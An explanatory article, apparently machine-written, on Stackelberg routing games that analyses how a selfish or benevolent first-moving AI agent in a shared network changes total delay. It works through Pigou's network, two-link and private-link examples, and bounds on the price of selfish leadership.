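# First-mover commitment by an AI agent in a shared network: what Stackelberg routing theory says about total cost

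## What is a routing game, and what does it mean to commit first?

A routing game is a mathematical model of several parties who send traffic through a network that slows down as it fills. Transport researchers have used such models for roads since the 1950s, and computer scientists later applied them to data networks and to jobs on shared servers. Everyone chooses at once in the ordinary version, but in a Stackelberg routing game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one party commits to its choice first and the others adapt to it.

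Suppose two companies have AI agents that send data between the same two cities over two cables. One cable is fast when nearly empty but slows as its load rises. The other is slow but takes the same time however much it carries. Each agent can divide its company's data between the cables. One agent commits first by announcing a split that it cannot change, and the other then chooses. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) starts from almost this case, with a "forceful" firm and a "pliant" one in place of the agents. Whether the total delay for both companies is higher or lower than if they had chosen at the same time depends largely on the first agent's aim. A selfish agent may crowd the fast cable to push its rival off it, while one that aims to reduce the total delay can use its first move to spread the traffic better.

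### Links, latency and social cost

A link is any shared resource, such as a cable, a road or a server. Its latency function ℓ(x) gives the delay per unit of traffic when the link's load is x, and it never decreases as the load grows. A player's flow is the amount of traffic it has to send. Its cost is the amount of traffic it puts on each link times that link's latency, summed over all the links it uses. For example, putting 0.2 units on a link with latency 3 adds 0.6 to the player's cost.

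The social cost is the sum of all players' costs, or equivalently the sum of each link's load multiplied by its latency. It does not depend on who bears the delay, so shifting an hour of delay from one company to the other leaves it unchanged. A first mover that gains while its rival loses therefore raises the social cost only if the rival's loss is larger than its own gain.

Most of the results ahead concern parallel links, which are separate links from one origin to one destination, and linear latencies of the form ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative.

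### Pigou's network

The economist Arthur Pigou studied the standard example in 1920. One unit of traffic is split between two parallel links. The slow link always has latency 1. The fast link has latency x, equal to its load, so it is no slower than the slow link even when it carries all the traffic.

If a planner controlled all the traffic and put a fraction x on the fast link, the total delay would be x² + (1 − x). The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, which gives the minimum total of 0.75. Half the traffic then has a delay of 1/2 and the other half a delay of 1.

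Suppose instead that the traffic belongs to many users, each too small to affect any delay. As long as the fast link carries less than the full unit, anyone on the slow link can save time by switching. So they all switch, everyone's delay is 1, and the social cost is 1.00. Compared with the planner's solution, half the users are worse off and none are better off.

This outcome is a Wardrop equilibrium, named after John Wardrop, who described it in his 1952 work on road traffic. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) still uses it as the standard concept for small users. At equilibrium, every link in use has the same latency, and no unused link has a lower one. An equilibrium minimises the sum of the areas under the latency curves up to each link's load. In Pigou's network, this sum is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1, whereas the planner's function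 is x² + (1 − x). The difference is the delay that users impose on each other and ignore when choosing a route.

The price of anarchy is the highest ratio, across a class of networks, of the social cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible social cost. Pigou's network has a ratio of 1/0.75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that with small users and linear latencies, no network has a higher ratio, regardless of how many links it has or how they connect.

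Their proof starts by halving the equilibrium flow on every link. With latencies ax + b, the halved flow is the best way to carry half the traffic. Its total cost is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because the part of the cost that grows with the square of the load falls to a quarter and the rest falls only to a half. In Pigou's network, the halved flow puts half a unit on the fast link, at a cost of 1/4. Each unit of traffic added after that raises the total by at least the latency that users face in the full equilibrium, which is 1 here, so adding the other half of the traffic adds at least half the equilibrium total. The cost of carrying all the traffic is therefore at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium cost, however it is routed, and the best routing in Pigou's network achieves exactly 3/4.

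The restriction to linear latencies matters because without it the ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest cost has no upper limit. If the fast link has latency x^p instead of x, small users still all take it and the social cost is still 1. But for large p the fast link has almost no latency until it is nearly full, so a planner can greatly reduce the social cost by diverting a little traffic. At p = 10 the lowest social cost is about 0.285. At p = 100 a planner who sends under 5% of the traffic to the slow link reduces it to about 0.055, and the ratio is above 18. Roughgarden and Tardos prove a weaker guarantee that holds for any continuous latency functions that never fall with load: the social cost at equilibrium is no more than that of the best routing of twice as much traffic.

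### Large players

Unlike a commuter, a company that sends three-fifths of all the traffic slows down its own data already on the fast link when it moves more there, and a sensible agent takes this into account. Routing theorists call such a player atomic and splittable because it controls a sizeable flow and can divide it among links. It aims to minimise its own total delay. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium when every player has chosen its best split given what the others do.

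A large player compares links by a different quantity from the one small users compare. Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, gives the condition for general networks. On parallel links it amounts to this: for each player, the sum

latency + (own flow on the link) × (slope of the latency function)

is the same on every link the player uses, and no lower on any link it leaves empty. The slope is the extra delay per extra unit of load. For a small user the second term vanishes, which leaves equal latencies. For a planner the own flow is the entire load. A large player sits between the two, since it counts the congestion it inflicts on itself and ignores what it inflicts on others.

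*The Computation of Equilibria in Congestion Networks* (Polpinit, 2009) works this out for Pigou's network with two companies whose flows are 3/5 and 2/5. Call their flows on the fast link g and h. The fast link's latency has slope 1 and the slow link's latency is 1, so the two conditions are (g + h) + g = 1 and (g + h) + h = 1. Both companies therefore put 1/3 on the fast link, and the larger one sends its extra traffic on the slow link. The fast link's load is 2/3 and the social cost is 7/9, about 0.778, far closer to the planner's 0.75 than to the crowd's 1.00.

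For n equal companies, the same arithmetic gives a load of n/(n + 1) on the fast link. The social cost is about 0.917 with ten companies and 0.990 with a hundred, and the crowd is the limit as n grows. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) gives a related limit for players who must each choose a single route. If latencies are linear and their slopes are bounded below by a positive constant, the price of anarchy tends to 4/3 as each player's share of the traffic vanishes.

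Concentrating traffic among a few large players does not raise social cost on parallel links open to everyone, by a result of Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler that Swamy cites, but it can when some links are private. Goldberg and Polpinit discuss a network in which two players have a private link each and share a third. Small users produce a social cost of 567,000, close to the optimum of 566,550, while two large players choosing simultaneously produce 576,404. In networks of this kind, large players tend to overuse the shared link because that relieves their private links.

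### Going first

Stackelberg originally studied two competing companies. In routing, the leader first fixes how much of its flow goes on each link and cannot change this later. The followers see the leader's choice and then choose their own routes, treating the leader's traffic as part of the network. If the leader puts flow s on a link with latency ℓ(x), the link's latency becomes ℓ(x + s) for the followers, where x is their own total flow on it.

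The leader knows how the followers will respond, so it can choose its own routes with that response in mind. In Pigou's network, if the leader puts an amount s of traffic on the fast link, a single large follower with enough traffic does best to put (1 − s)/2 there. Each unit the leader adds to the link therefore reduces the follower's traffic on it by half a unit. A player in a simultaneous game cannot influence its rival this way, because the rival's choice does not depend on the player's.

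Committing first helps the leader only because it can't revise its choice later. Suppose the company with 3/5 of the traffic leads and puts 1/2 on the fast link, which is its best selfish commitment. The follower responds by putting 1/4 there. The leader would then prefer to have only 3/8 on the fast link, and would move the difference if it could.

An agent therefore leads only if its rival observes its commitment before responding. If it sends its data at noon and the rival chooses at one o'clock without having seen that choice, they are playing the simultaneous game. Ghosh and Reddy (2026), in *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints*, define leadership in the same way, though their leader announces a schedule for many periods at once. They also point out that if the follower has several equally good responses, the leader's cost can depend on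 which one the follower picks, and the leader cannot enforce the one it prefers. They follow the usual practice of considering only commitments with a single best response. In Pigou's network with a large follower, there is always exactly one best response.

The AI system does not have to be the leader. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, mainly study a fleet that goes last. Human drivers pick their routes, and the fleet's controller then assigns its vehicles, knowing the resulting flows.

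A selfish leader minimises its own cost, while a benevolent leader minimises the social cost. Swamy gives the example of a network manager who controls a fixed share of the traffic and routes it by considering how the remaining users will react.

### Compared with what?

When the company with 3/5 of the traffic leads selfishly in Pigou's network, the social cost is 0.8125. Researchers use two comparisons to judge such a cost, and whether it seems high depends on which one is used.

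The total cost when one company commits first is 8.3% above the optimum of 0.75. This figure includes all the waste that comes from letting companies choose for themselves. In many networks, most of that waste has nothing to do with who goes first, and in this one, nearly half of it is already present when the two companies choose at the same time. Simultaneous choice gives a total cost of 0.778, and commitment raises it by 4.5%. Only this second figure isolates the effect of commitment. Multiplying the 1.037 ratio of simultaneous play to the optimum by the 1.045 ratio of leadership to simultaneous play gives the overall ratio of 1.083.

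The price of anarchy uses the optimum as its baseline, while Goldberg and Polpinit's price of selfish leadership is the worst ratio of the social cost with a selfish leader to the social cost when the same players choose simultaneously. Polpinit notes this choice of baseline but still uses the optimum as an intermediate step in proofs. Simultaneous play can never have a lower social cost than the optimum, so an upper bound on the ratio to the optimum is also an upper bound on the ratio to simultaneous play, though often a loose one. Work on benevolent leaders mostly reports how close the leader gets to the optimum, so its numbers are not comparable with the price of selfish leadership without conversion.

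The words "the same players" also matter. The total of 0.8125 is almost a fifth below the crowd's 1.00 because two large companies replaced the crowd, and it would have been lower still if neither company had gone first. Someone who compared only those two totals could wrongly credit the leader with the saving.

### What the theory takes for granted

Whether these results apply to AI agents depends on three assumptions, one of which concerns the size of the other users. A leader may face one large rival, a handful of them or a crowd. These are different games, and results for one do not automatically hold for another. Roughgarden and Tardos call it unrealistic that their basic model assumes infinitely many users, each controlling a negligible amount of traffic.

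Another assumption is that followers respond optimally, though small errors need not matter much. If users settle for any route within a factor 1 + ε of the fastest, Roughgarden and Tardos's comparison with doubled traffic still holds up to a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) for ε below 1, or about 1.22 when ε is 0.1. This allows for imprecise measurement, but not for followers with other aims or habits, and agents built on large language models (LLMs) may have both. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that shared network resources over many rounds, under instructions that did not frame the game as zero-sum, tended towards cooperative outcomes and often reasoned about fairness. The title of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a different departure, in which agents and people react to the same warning in opposite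 ways.

The remaining assumption is that followers can see the commitment and have reason to trust it. The leader in Pigou's network would like to retreat from 1/2 to 3/8 once its rival has given way. A rival that expects this retreat will not give way, so an agent's announcement counts as a commitment only if something stops the agent from going back on it.

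## How does a selfish first mover change the total delay?

A selfish leader usually increases the total delay when both players can use the same links. The leader lowers its own delay by sending more traffic over the fast link. The follower then moves some of its traffic off that link, and its delay rises by more than the leader's falls. The size of the effect depends on the players' alternatives. The effect disappears when every shared link's latency is proportional to its load, and it can reverse, reducing the total delay, when one player has a much worse alternative than the other.

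### Two links worked in full

Goldberg and Polpinit's main example has two parallel links. Link 1's latency equals its load, and link 2's latency is always 2. Player 1 has a flow of 1, and player 2 has a flow of 2/3.

Suppose the players choose at the same time, with player 1 sending flow g on link 1 and player 2 sending flow h. Each player adds traffic to link 1 until the latency there plus its own flow there reaches 2, the latency of link 2. So (g + h) + g = 2 and (g + h) + h = 2, which gives g = h = 2/3. That is all of player 2's traffic, and player 1 sends its other 1/3 on link 2.

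Now let player 1 commit first. Player 2's condition has not changed, but g is now a fact that it has to live with, so it puts h = 1 − g/2 on link 1. (This holds for g of 2/3 or more. Below that, player 2 would like to put more on link 1 than it has, and simply puts all of it there.) The load on link 1 is then 1 + g/2, and player 1's cost is

g(1 + g/2) + 2(1 − g) = 2 − g + g²/2,

which is lowest at g = 1. The leader puts all its traffic on link 1, and the follower retreats from 2/3 to 1/2.

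| | Player 1 on link 1 | Player 2 on link 1 | Load on link 1 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 14/9 (1.556) | 8/9 (0.889) | 22/9 (2.444) |
| Player 1 leads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 (1.500) | 13/12 (1.083) | 31/12 (2.583) |

The leader's cost falls by 1/18 (3.6%), while the follower's rises by 7/36 (22%). The social cost therefore rises by 5/36, to 93/88 (about 1.057) times its previous value.

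A planner would achieve a lower social cost than either outcome. If X is the load on link 1, the social cost is X² + 2(5/3 − X), which equals 7/3 + (X − 1)². The minimum is therefore 7/3, with one unit on link 1, and any load above that raises the social cost by the square of the excess. When the players choose simultaneously, the excess is 1/3 and the increase is 1/9. With a leader, the excess is 1/2 and the increase is 1/4, more than twice as much. The total depends only on how much traffic is on link 1, not on whose it is, because both players have the same alternative.

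### Why the follower gives up less than the leader takes

The leader adds 1/3 to link 1 and the follower withdraws 1/6. If the follower withdrew the full 1/3, the latency on link 1 would return to 4/3, but the follower would have only 1/3 of a unit left there. Any traffic it added would then slow down less of its own traffic than before, so it would move some back. It settles where the rise in latency exactly offsets the fall in its own flow. With a linear latency, this happens when it has withdrawn half of what the leader added.

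This partial retreat also explains why the gain and the loss are so unequal. Suppose the leader adds a tiny amount ε to link 1, starting from the simultaneous outcome. Its previous choice was already the best one if the follower stays put, so the addition alone barely changes the total delay of its own traffic. The leader gains because the follower responds by taking ε/2 off the link. This lowers the latency by ε/2 for the 2/3 of a unit that the leader already has there, which reduces the leader's total delay by ε/3.

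The follower's withdrawal also barely changes its own delay, for the same reason. But the leader's extra traffic raises the latency by ε on the 2/3 of a unit that the follower has on the link, which adds 2ε/3 to the follower's delay. The first bit of extra traffic therefore adds twice as much to the follower's delay as it takes off the leader's. Each further bit saves the leader less, until at g = 1 it saves nothing. Over the whole move, the follower loses 3.5 times what the leader gains.

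A leader may also have less traffic than it would like to put on the fast link. Polpinit considers Pigou's network when the company with 2/5 of the traffic leads. Like its larger rival, this company would want to put 1/2 on the fast link, but it has only 2/5, so it puts all of that there. The total delay is 0.79, against 0.778 when both companies choose at once. Polpinit then has the smaller company try to make the total delay as large as possible, however much delay it suffers itself, and the result is again 0.79. In this network, at this size, a rival could not tell from the routing whether the leader was trying to save itself time or do damage.

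*Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* reports a similar imbalance in a richer model, in which two players send traffic through shared relays over many periods. Across the paper's range of starting conditions, the leader's cost falls and the follower's rises. The leader's gain approaches about 39.3, while the follower's loss approaches about 117.8, roughly three times as much. When the relays have equal charge, each player would deliver half of the traffic if they chose simultaneously, but the leader delivers about 64% if it commits first. These figures are not comparable with the delays above, because costs in this model are quadratic and the amount of traffic delivered can vary, but they are some evidence that the imbalance also occurs outside two-link networks.

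### Counting savings instead of costs

When a player's only alternative to a shared link has a fixed latency c, there is a shorter way to do these sums. Let the player have total flow f, put x of it on the shared link, and let X be the load there from both players. If the shared link's latency equals its load, the player's cost is

xX + (f − x)c = fc − x(c − X).

The first term, fc, is the total delay the player's traffic would have if it never used the shared link, and it is fixed. The player therefore minimises its delay by maximising the saving, x(c − X), which is its traffic on the shared link times the time each unit saves there. Its total flow, f, affects this choice only by capping x.

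If both players' alternative routes have the same delay c and both players have enough traffic, each puts c/3 on the shared link when they choose at the same time, and each saves c²/9 in total time. If one leads, the leader puts c/2 there and saves c²/8, while the follower puts c/4 there and saves c²/16. With c = 2, these formulas give the savings in the two-link example, which are 4/9 each when the players choose at the same time, and 1/2 for the leader and 1/4 for the follower when one leads. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) tabulates the same fractions for two companies that choose how much of a good to produce, with profit in place of time saved.

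The combined saving falls from 2/9 of c² to 3/16 of c², a loss of 5/32 of the saving, or nearly 16%. The same change raises social cost by only 5.7%, but that percentage depends on how much traffic would have used link 2 anyway. If player 1 has another ten units of traffic, it will send all ten on link 2 whether it leads or not. The social cost then rises by only 0.6%, from 22.44 to 22.58, though the extra delay is still 5/36 and the follower is exactly as badly off as it was without the extra traffic. So in a large system, total delay can rise by a small percentage even when users lose a sizeable share of the shared link's benefit.

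The follower's loss is an example of a more general result. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) studied symmetric two-player games with a single symmetric equilibrium, in which a player who always responds optimally does steadily better, or steadily worse, as its opponent's choice increases. In such games the follower ends up either ahead of the leader or worse off than if both had chosen at once. The saving game with equal alternatives meets these conditions if both players have enough traffic. The follower is then worse off than if both had chosen at once, because the leader's extra traffic slows it down.

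### Shared links where going first changes nothing

The two-link example is extreme in one respect, since link 2 never slows down. Goldberg and Polpinit also solve the general case of two shared links with latencies a₁x + b₁ and a₂x + b₂. They give one formula for the social cost when the players choose at once and another for when one leads, both valid as long as each player's preferred split is one that it has the traffic to make. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

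extra social cost = 5(b₁ − b₂)² / 144(a₁ + a₂).

For the two-link example, with b₁ = 0, b₂ = 2 and slopes of 1 and 0, this formula gives 20/144, or 5/36, as before. The result doesn't depend on the players' flows, only on the difference between the links' fixed latencies (their latencies when empty) and on how steeply latency rises with traffic on each link. Because the difference is squared, the result can never be negative, so a selfish leader cannot lower the total delay when both players split their traffic over the same two links.

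The increase in total delay shrinks quickly when the slower link also congests. In another of Polpinit's examples, each player has one unit of traffic and the links have latencies x and 2x + 1. The leader raises its traffic on the first link from 7/9 to 5/6, the follower cuts its own from 7/9 to 3/4, and the total delay rises from 3.259 to 3.271, or less than 0.4%.

If the fixed latencies are equal, the formula gives zero. The important case is when both are zero, which makes each link's latency proportional to its load. Polpinit proves that with two players and any number of shared links of this kind, the price of selfish leadership is exactly 1. The flows are the same whether one player leads or both choose simultaneously.

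The proof starts from an even split, in which each player spreads its traffic so that it adds the same latency to every link. All the links are then equally slow, and neither player wants to change. Suppose the leader commits an extra amount t to link 1, taken from link 2. The follower moves t/2 the other way, as before, but link 1 still ends up slower, and this time the leader already has traffic on it. To first order, the delay this adds to the leader's existing traffic on link 1 equals the delay saved on link 2. The traffic the leader moved is now on the slower link, which adds (a₁ + a₂)t²/2 to its total delay. This is positive whichever way the leader shifts traffic, so it does best to keep the even split.

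For example, suppose two links have latencies x and 2x, the leader has a flow of 1, and the follower has a flow of 2/3. In the even split, the leader puts 2/3 on the first link and 1/3 on the second, and both links have latency 10/9. If the leader commits an extra 0.1 to the first link, its cost rises from 1.111 to 1.126, even after the follower moves some of its own flow to the second link.

Links that behave like this have no delay when empty. That is a fair approximation for identical servers with long queues, where almost all of the delay is waiting, but a poor one for two roads of different lengths. A first mover can gain an advantage when one option is much faster than another at low load.

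### Private alternatives bring the effect back

The cancellation in that proof works only if the follower's displaced traffic moves to a link where it adds to the leader's delay, so it fails if the follower moves that traffic to a link that only the follower uses.

Polpinit illustrates this with three parallel links. Each player has one unit of traffic and a private link with latency x, and both share a link with latency 2x. All the latencies are proportional to load, so with open access the leader would have no advantage. When both choose at once, each puts 1/4 on the shared link, and the social cost is 1.625. A planner would have each put 1/5 there, for a social cost of 1.6. If one player leads, it raises its traffic on the shared link to 2/7, the follower cuts its own to 5/21, and the social cost is about 1.640. That is 0.9% higher than when both choose at once, whereas with open access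 there would be no increase. Here, the traffic that the follower moves off the shared link slows only the follower's private link.

In *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes*, Catoni and Pallottino (1991) used numerical examples to show that, contrary to intuition, when players of different sizes share a network, the total cost need not fall if fewer of them act independently. Polpinit credits them with the observation that started the work on selfish leaders, which they made in a network with two private links and one shared link.

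### When the total falls

So far, the total delay has either stayed the same or risen. Private alternatives also make it possible for a selfish leader to reduce it, as a small example shows.

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a cable whose latency equals its load. Each also has a private route with a fixed latency, 10 for A and 7 for B. Company A has 7 units of traffic and B has 2. If neither used the cable, the social cost would be 70 + 14 = 84. Any use of the cable brings the social cost below 84.

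If A and B choose at the same time, A's condition is (g + h) + g = 10 and B's is (g + h) + h = 7, so A puts g = 13/3 on the cable and B puts h = 4/3. If A leads, B responds with h = (7 − g)/2. A's saving is then g(6.5 − g/2), which is largest when A commits g = 6.5, and B puts 0.25 on the cable. The table also shows what happens if B leads and what a planner would do.

| | A on the cable | B on the cable | Load | A's cost | B's cost | Social cost |
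|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4.33 | 1.33 | 5.67 | 51.22 | 12.22 | 63.44 |
| A leads | 6.50 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 48.88 | 13.94 | 62.81 |
| B leads | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 54.00 | 12.00 | 66.00 |
| Planner | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 45.00 | 14.00 | 59.00 |

When A moves first, the social cost falls by about 0.63, or 1%, although A is not trying to reduce it. A sends more traffic over the cable for the same reason as the leader in the two-link example. This makes the cable more congested than before and moves its load further from the planner's load of 5.

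The total delay still falls because A's traffic replaces some of B's on the cable, and A's alternative route is slower than B's. Each unit sent by the alternative route has a delay of 10 for A and 7 for B. A's commitment displaces about 1.08 units of B's traffic, and replacing them with A's traffic saves 3 per unit, or 3.25 in all. A also puts another 1.08 units on the cable. These save 10.83 by avoiding A's private route but add 13.45 to the total delay on the cable, a net increase of 2.62. Together, the two effects reduce the total delay by 0.63. In the two-link example, only the increase from the extra traffic occurs, because both players have the same alternative and swapping their traffic saves nothing.

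If B leads, both effects raise the social cost. B fills the cable with traffic that already had a fairly good route and pushes out some of A's traffic, which had no such route. B gains 0.22, A loses 2.78, and the social cost rises by 4%.

As in the two-link example, each unit of a small push by the leader reduces its own delay by half its flow on the shared link and raises the follower's delay by the follower's full flow there. The total delay therefore falls at first if the leader already has more than twice as much traffic on the link as the follower. This cannot happen when the alternatives are equal and neither player is short of traffic, because both then have the same amount on the link. Here A has 4.33 on the link, which is more than twice B's 1.33.

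A selfish leader pushes past the point where the total delay is lowest, so its advantage has to be somewhat larger than this for its whole commitment to help. With B's alternative at 7 and the flows as given, the first small push lowers the total once the delay on A's alternative is above 8.75, but A's full commitment lowers it only when that delay is between 9.5 and 14. From 14 upward, B stays off the cable even when both choose at once, so A has no traffic to displace.

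The load on the cable rises whichever company leads, and it rises more in the case where the total delay falls. An outside observer who sees only the congestion on the shared link therefore cannot tell whether a first mover has done harm. The observer would also have to know where the displaced traffic went instead, and how much worse that was.

Polpinit's thesis ends with the question of whether the social cost can ever be lower with a selfish leader than when the players choose simultaneously. Polpinit regards the answer as obvious for two players and unclear for more. For two shared links, the formula above shows that the total cannot fall as long as both players can make the splits they want. With private links, it can fall even with two players, in a network much like one Polpinit studied. Both networks have a shared link with latency equal to its load and a private route of fixed latency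 for each player. In Polpinit's network, the private routes had latencies of 2.75 for the leader and 3.5 for the follower, and leadership raised the total by about 7%. Polpinit found those numbers with a computer search for the largest increase, which moves away from networks where the leader has the worse private route.

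## How large can the extra cost be?

When two large players share parallel links with linear latencies, a selfish leader raises the social cost by 7.3% in some networks. The increase never exceeds about 32%, however many links there are, and the true maximum lies between those figures. The increase can be much larger with steeper latencies, reaching 69% in one two-link network. For convex latencies in general (those whose slope never falls as the load grows), the social cost never more than doubles.

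### Why the total cannot more than double

Let C be the lowest social cost a planner could achieve. The proof shows that each self-interested player can keep its own cost at or below C.

After seeing the leader's commitment, the follower can work out the planner's load for every link and top up the links that the leader has left below that load. These links always have enough room, because the planner's loads add up to the traffic of both players. All of the follower's traffic then travels on links that are no more congested than the planner would have made them, so its total delay is at most C, and its best response gives no more delay than this.

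The leader can commit to the split it would have chosen in the simultaneous game, and the follower will then respond as it would have there. The leader's cost is therefore never higher than in the simultaneous game. In that game it could also have topped up the links around its rival's traffic, so its cost there is at most C. Adding the two players' costs gives a social cost of at most 2C.

Goldberg and Polpinit reach the same bound of 2 with a different fallback, in which the leader steers the follower so that their combined traffic matches the planner's. They write that the bound "seems to apply" to nonlinear latencies too. The argument above confirms this for convex latencies, since it does not depend on the latencies being straight lines.

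The bound compares the total cost with the planner's cost, so it includes the extra cost the players would have caused even if no one had gone first. It is therefore a strong guarantee about the total cost but only loosely limits the harm from going first.

### From 2 to 4/3

Linear latencies allow a sharper result, because the slowest link the planner uses is at most twice as slow as the fastest one it uses. On a link with latency ax + b, one more unit of traffic adds 2ax + b to the social cost. The planner equalises this quantity at some value M across all the links it uses, so the latency on each of them is (M + b)/2, which is at least M/2 and at most M.

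Let ℓ be the lowest latency among the links the planner uses, let the players' traffic add up to 1, and let α be the leader's part of it. A follower that tops up links has two ceilings on its cost:

- Each unit of its traffic has a latency of at most 2ℓ, so its cost is at most 2(1 − α)ℓ.
- It fills only part of the planner's loads. The part it leaves unfilled amounts to α, and accounts for at least αℓ of the planner's cost, so the follower's cost is at most C − αℓ.

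Swapping the shares gives the leader's ceilings, 2αℓ and C − (1 − α)ℓ. Adding the first ceiling for both players gives a social cost of at most 2ℓ, and adding the second gives at most 2C − ℓ. The second bound is tighter until C reaches 1.5ℓ, and the first is tighter beyond that. At C = 1.5ℓ, both equal 4/3 of C, the same factor that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for a crowd of small users without a leader.

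To reach 4/3, both players would need equal traffic, and each would have to face as much delay as if all its traffic used the planner's slowest links. Goldberg and Polpinit show that this can't quite happen. Suppose at least a quarter of the planner's traffic has a latency within 16% of ℓ, and at least another quarter has a latency of 1.84ℓ or more. The links are then so unequal that the leader does well to route its traffic as if the follower did not exist. At least a quarter of the leader's traffic goes on the fast links, where the latency stays at or below 1.66ℓ even after the follower arrives, so the leader's average latency is at most 1.915ℓ instead of 2ℓ. Otherwise, the leader steers the follower to the planner's loads, and the leader's own share of the resulting delay can't be as bad as the 4/3 argument assumed. Together, the two cases lower the bound from 4/3 to 1.322.

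That last figure needs a small correction, to about 1.324. The casework covers only players of nearly equal size, because a separate bound for unequal players rules out the other cases. The proof of that bound contains a minor error, and fixing it changes the result of the same casework.

### When one player is much smaller

The bound for unequal players matters here because an AI agent will often control only a small part of the traffic. Goldberg and Polpinit give it as 1 + 2α/3 when the leader's share α is below one half, and 1 + 2(1 − α)/3 when α is above one half. Their proof sets C at 1.5ℓ because this was the worst case for the 4/3 bound, but it is the worst case only for players of equal size.

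The ceilings above fix this. Let s be the smaller player's share, whether it leads or follows. The smaller player's cost is at most 2sℓ and the larger player's is at most C − sℓ, so the social cost is at most C + sℓ. The social cost is also still at most 2C − ℓ. These two limits are equal when C = (1 + s)ℓ, where their ratio to the planner's cost is 1 + s/(1 + s).

| Smaller player's share | Bound as printed | Bound the argument supports |
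|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.007 | 1.010 |
| 10% | 1.067 | 1.091 |
| 50% | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The published proof does not establish the printed formula, though the formula may still be true. Either way, when one player has 1% of the traffic, the total cost with a leader is within about 1% of the lowest possible, whichever player leads. This is because the small player can't displace much of its rival's traffic, and the large player gains little by displacing the small player's.

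The actual effect at small shares may well be zero. In Pigou's network with one unit of traffic, a leader with less than a third of the traffic already puts all of its share on the fast link when both players choose at once, so going first changes nothing. Going first also changes nothing when the follower has less than about 0.29 of the traffic, because pushing the follower's traffic off the fast link would leave the leader worse off.

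All of this assumes a single rival. It does not apply to an agent with 1% of the traffic that faces a dozen companies, because those companies would waste some capacity by competing with each other.

### The worst linear examples sit on a cliff

The two-link example in the previous section has a price of 93/88, or about 1.057, and Goldberg and Polpinit present this as the largest possible value for two shared links with linear latencies. But their calculation covers only cases where each player has enough traffic to make the split it wants. Polpinit later found a worse case by giving the follower less traffic. Polpinit's thesis lists the price for this case as 1.071 in one place and 1.075 in another, and recalculation supports 1.071.

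If the leader's flow stays at 1 and the follower's flow r falls below 2/3, the follower puts all of its flow on link 1, the fast link, when both choose at once, and would put more there if it had more. A small increase in the leader's flow on link 1 therefore doesn't displace the follower, which moves flow off the link only when the leader has more than 2(1 − r) on it.

The leader has two plans to compare. It can put 1 − r/2 on link 1, as it would in the simultaneous game, which lowers its cost by (1 − r/2)² compared with sending everything on link 2. Or it can put all its traffic on link 1, which makes the follower cut its own traffic there to 1/2 and lowers the leader's cost by 1/2. The plans are equally good at r = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. At r = 0.58, the leader chooses the first plan, and the social cost is the same as in the simultaneous game. At r = 0.59, it chooses the second, and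 the social cost is 7.2% higher. The increase peaks at 7.3% just above the threshold, which is the largest in this family of examples.

The leader is almost indifferent at that point, so a tiny change in the follower's size, or in the leader's estimate of it, determines whether total cost rises by 7% or not at all.

The worst case is also hard to find by computer because, near it, one step in the wrong direction drops the price to 1. Polpinit used hill climbing, which starts from random latencies and flows, changes them slightly, keeps any change that raises the price, and restarts when it gets stuck. The search ran up to 10,000 times and returned a follower of 0.59, just on the costly side of the threshold, but hill climbing can't rule out a worse case.

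Goldberg and Polpinit think two links may be the worst case among parallel-link networks. If they are right, the true maximum for linear latencies is probably much closer to 1.07 than to 1.32. In the example at the threshold, the led social cost is 11.5% above the planner's, so comparing it with the planner's cost cannot prove a bound below 1.115. Proving a smaller bound would require comparing the led outcome directly with the simultaneous one.

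### Steeper latencies

Polpinit's thesis reports prices of 1.091, 1.135 and 1.161 for a constant-latency link beside a fast link whose latency is quadratic, cubic or quartic, respectively. Goldberg and Polpinit give 1.169 for another quartic case. Recalculation confirms only the cubic figure. The quadratic example comes to about 1.08, the flows printed for the thesis's quartic example are not an equilibrium, and the 1.169 should be about 1.149. Examples built around the same kind of threshold show that none of these prices is close to the maximum.

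| Latency of fast link | Latency of slow link | Leader's flow | Follower's flow | Social cost, both at once | Social cost, led | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 0.586 | 2.258 | 2.422 | 1.073 |
| x² | 3.31 | 1 | 0.54 | 2.907 | 3.304 | 1.136 |
| x³ | 4.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.588 | 4.279 | 1.192 |
| x⁴ | 7 | 1 | 0.48 | 4.442 | 5.477 | 1.233 |
| x¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.0847 | 0.1434 | 1.69 |

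The last row is the steep version of Pigou's network. When both players choose at once, the leader keeps 0.073 of its traffic on the slow link to limit delay for the rest, and the outcome is within 0.2% of the planner's. When the leader moves first, it puts all its traffic on the fast link. Latency on that link rises from 0.012 to 0.092, and the follower moves about a third of its traffic to the slow link. The leader's total delay falls from 0.083 to 0.081, while the follower's rises from 0.002 to 0.062.

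In the simultaneous game, nearly all of the social cost comes from the delay of the leader's traffic on the slow link. When the leader commits first, it trades that delay for a slightly smaller one from congestion, and the follower has to take over most of the slow-link traffic. Each player's cost is then close to the planner's total cost, which is the upper limit on each player's cost in the proof of the bound of 2.

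The ratio approaches that limit as the exponent rises and the follower shrinks. With a latency of x to the power of 10,000, a leader with 0.98 and a follower with 0.024, it is about 1.92. For two players on shared parallel links, then, the ratio never exceeds 2 but can come arbitrarily close to it. Polpinit leaves open how large the price can be for unrestricted convex latencies.

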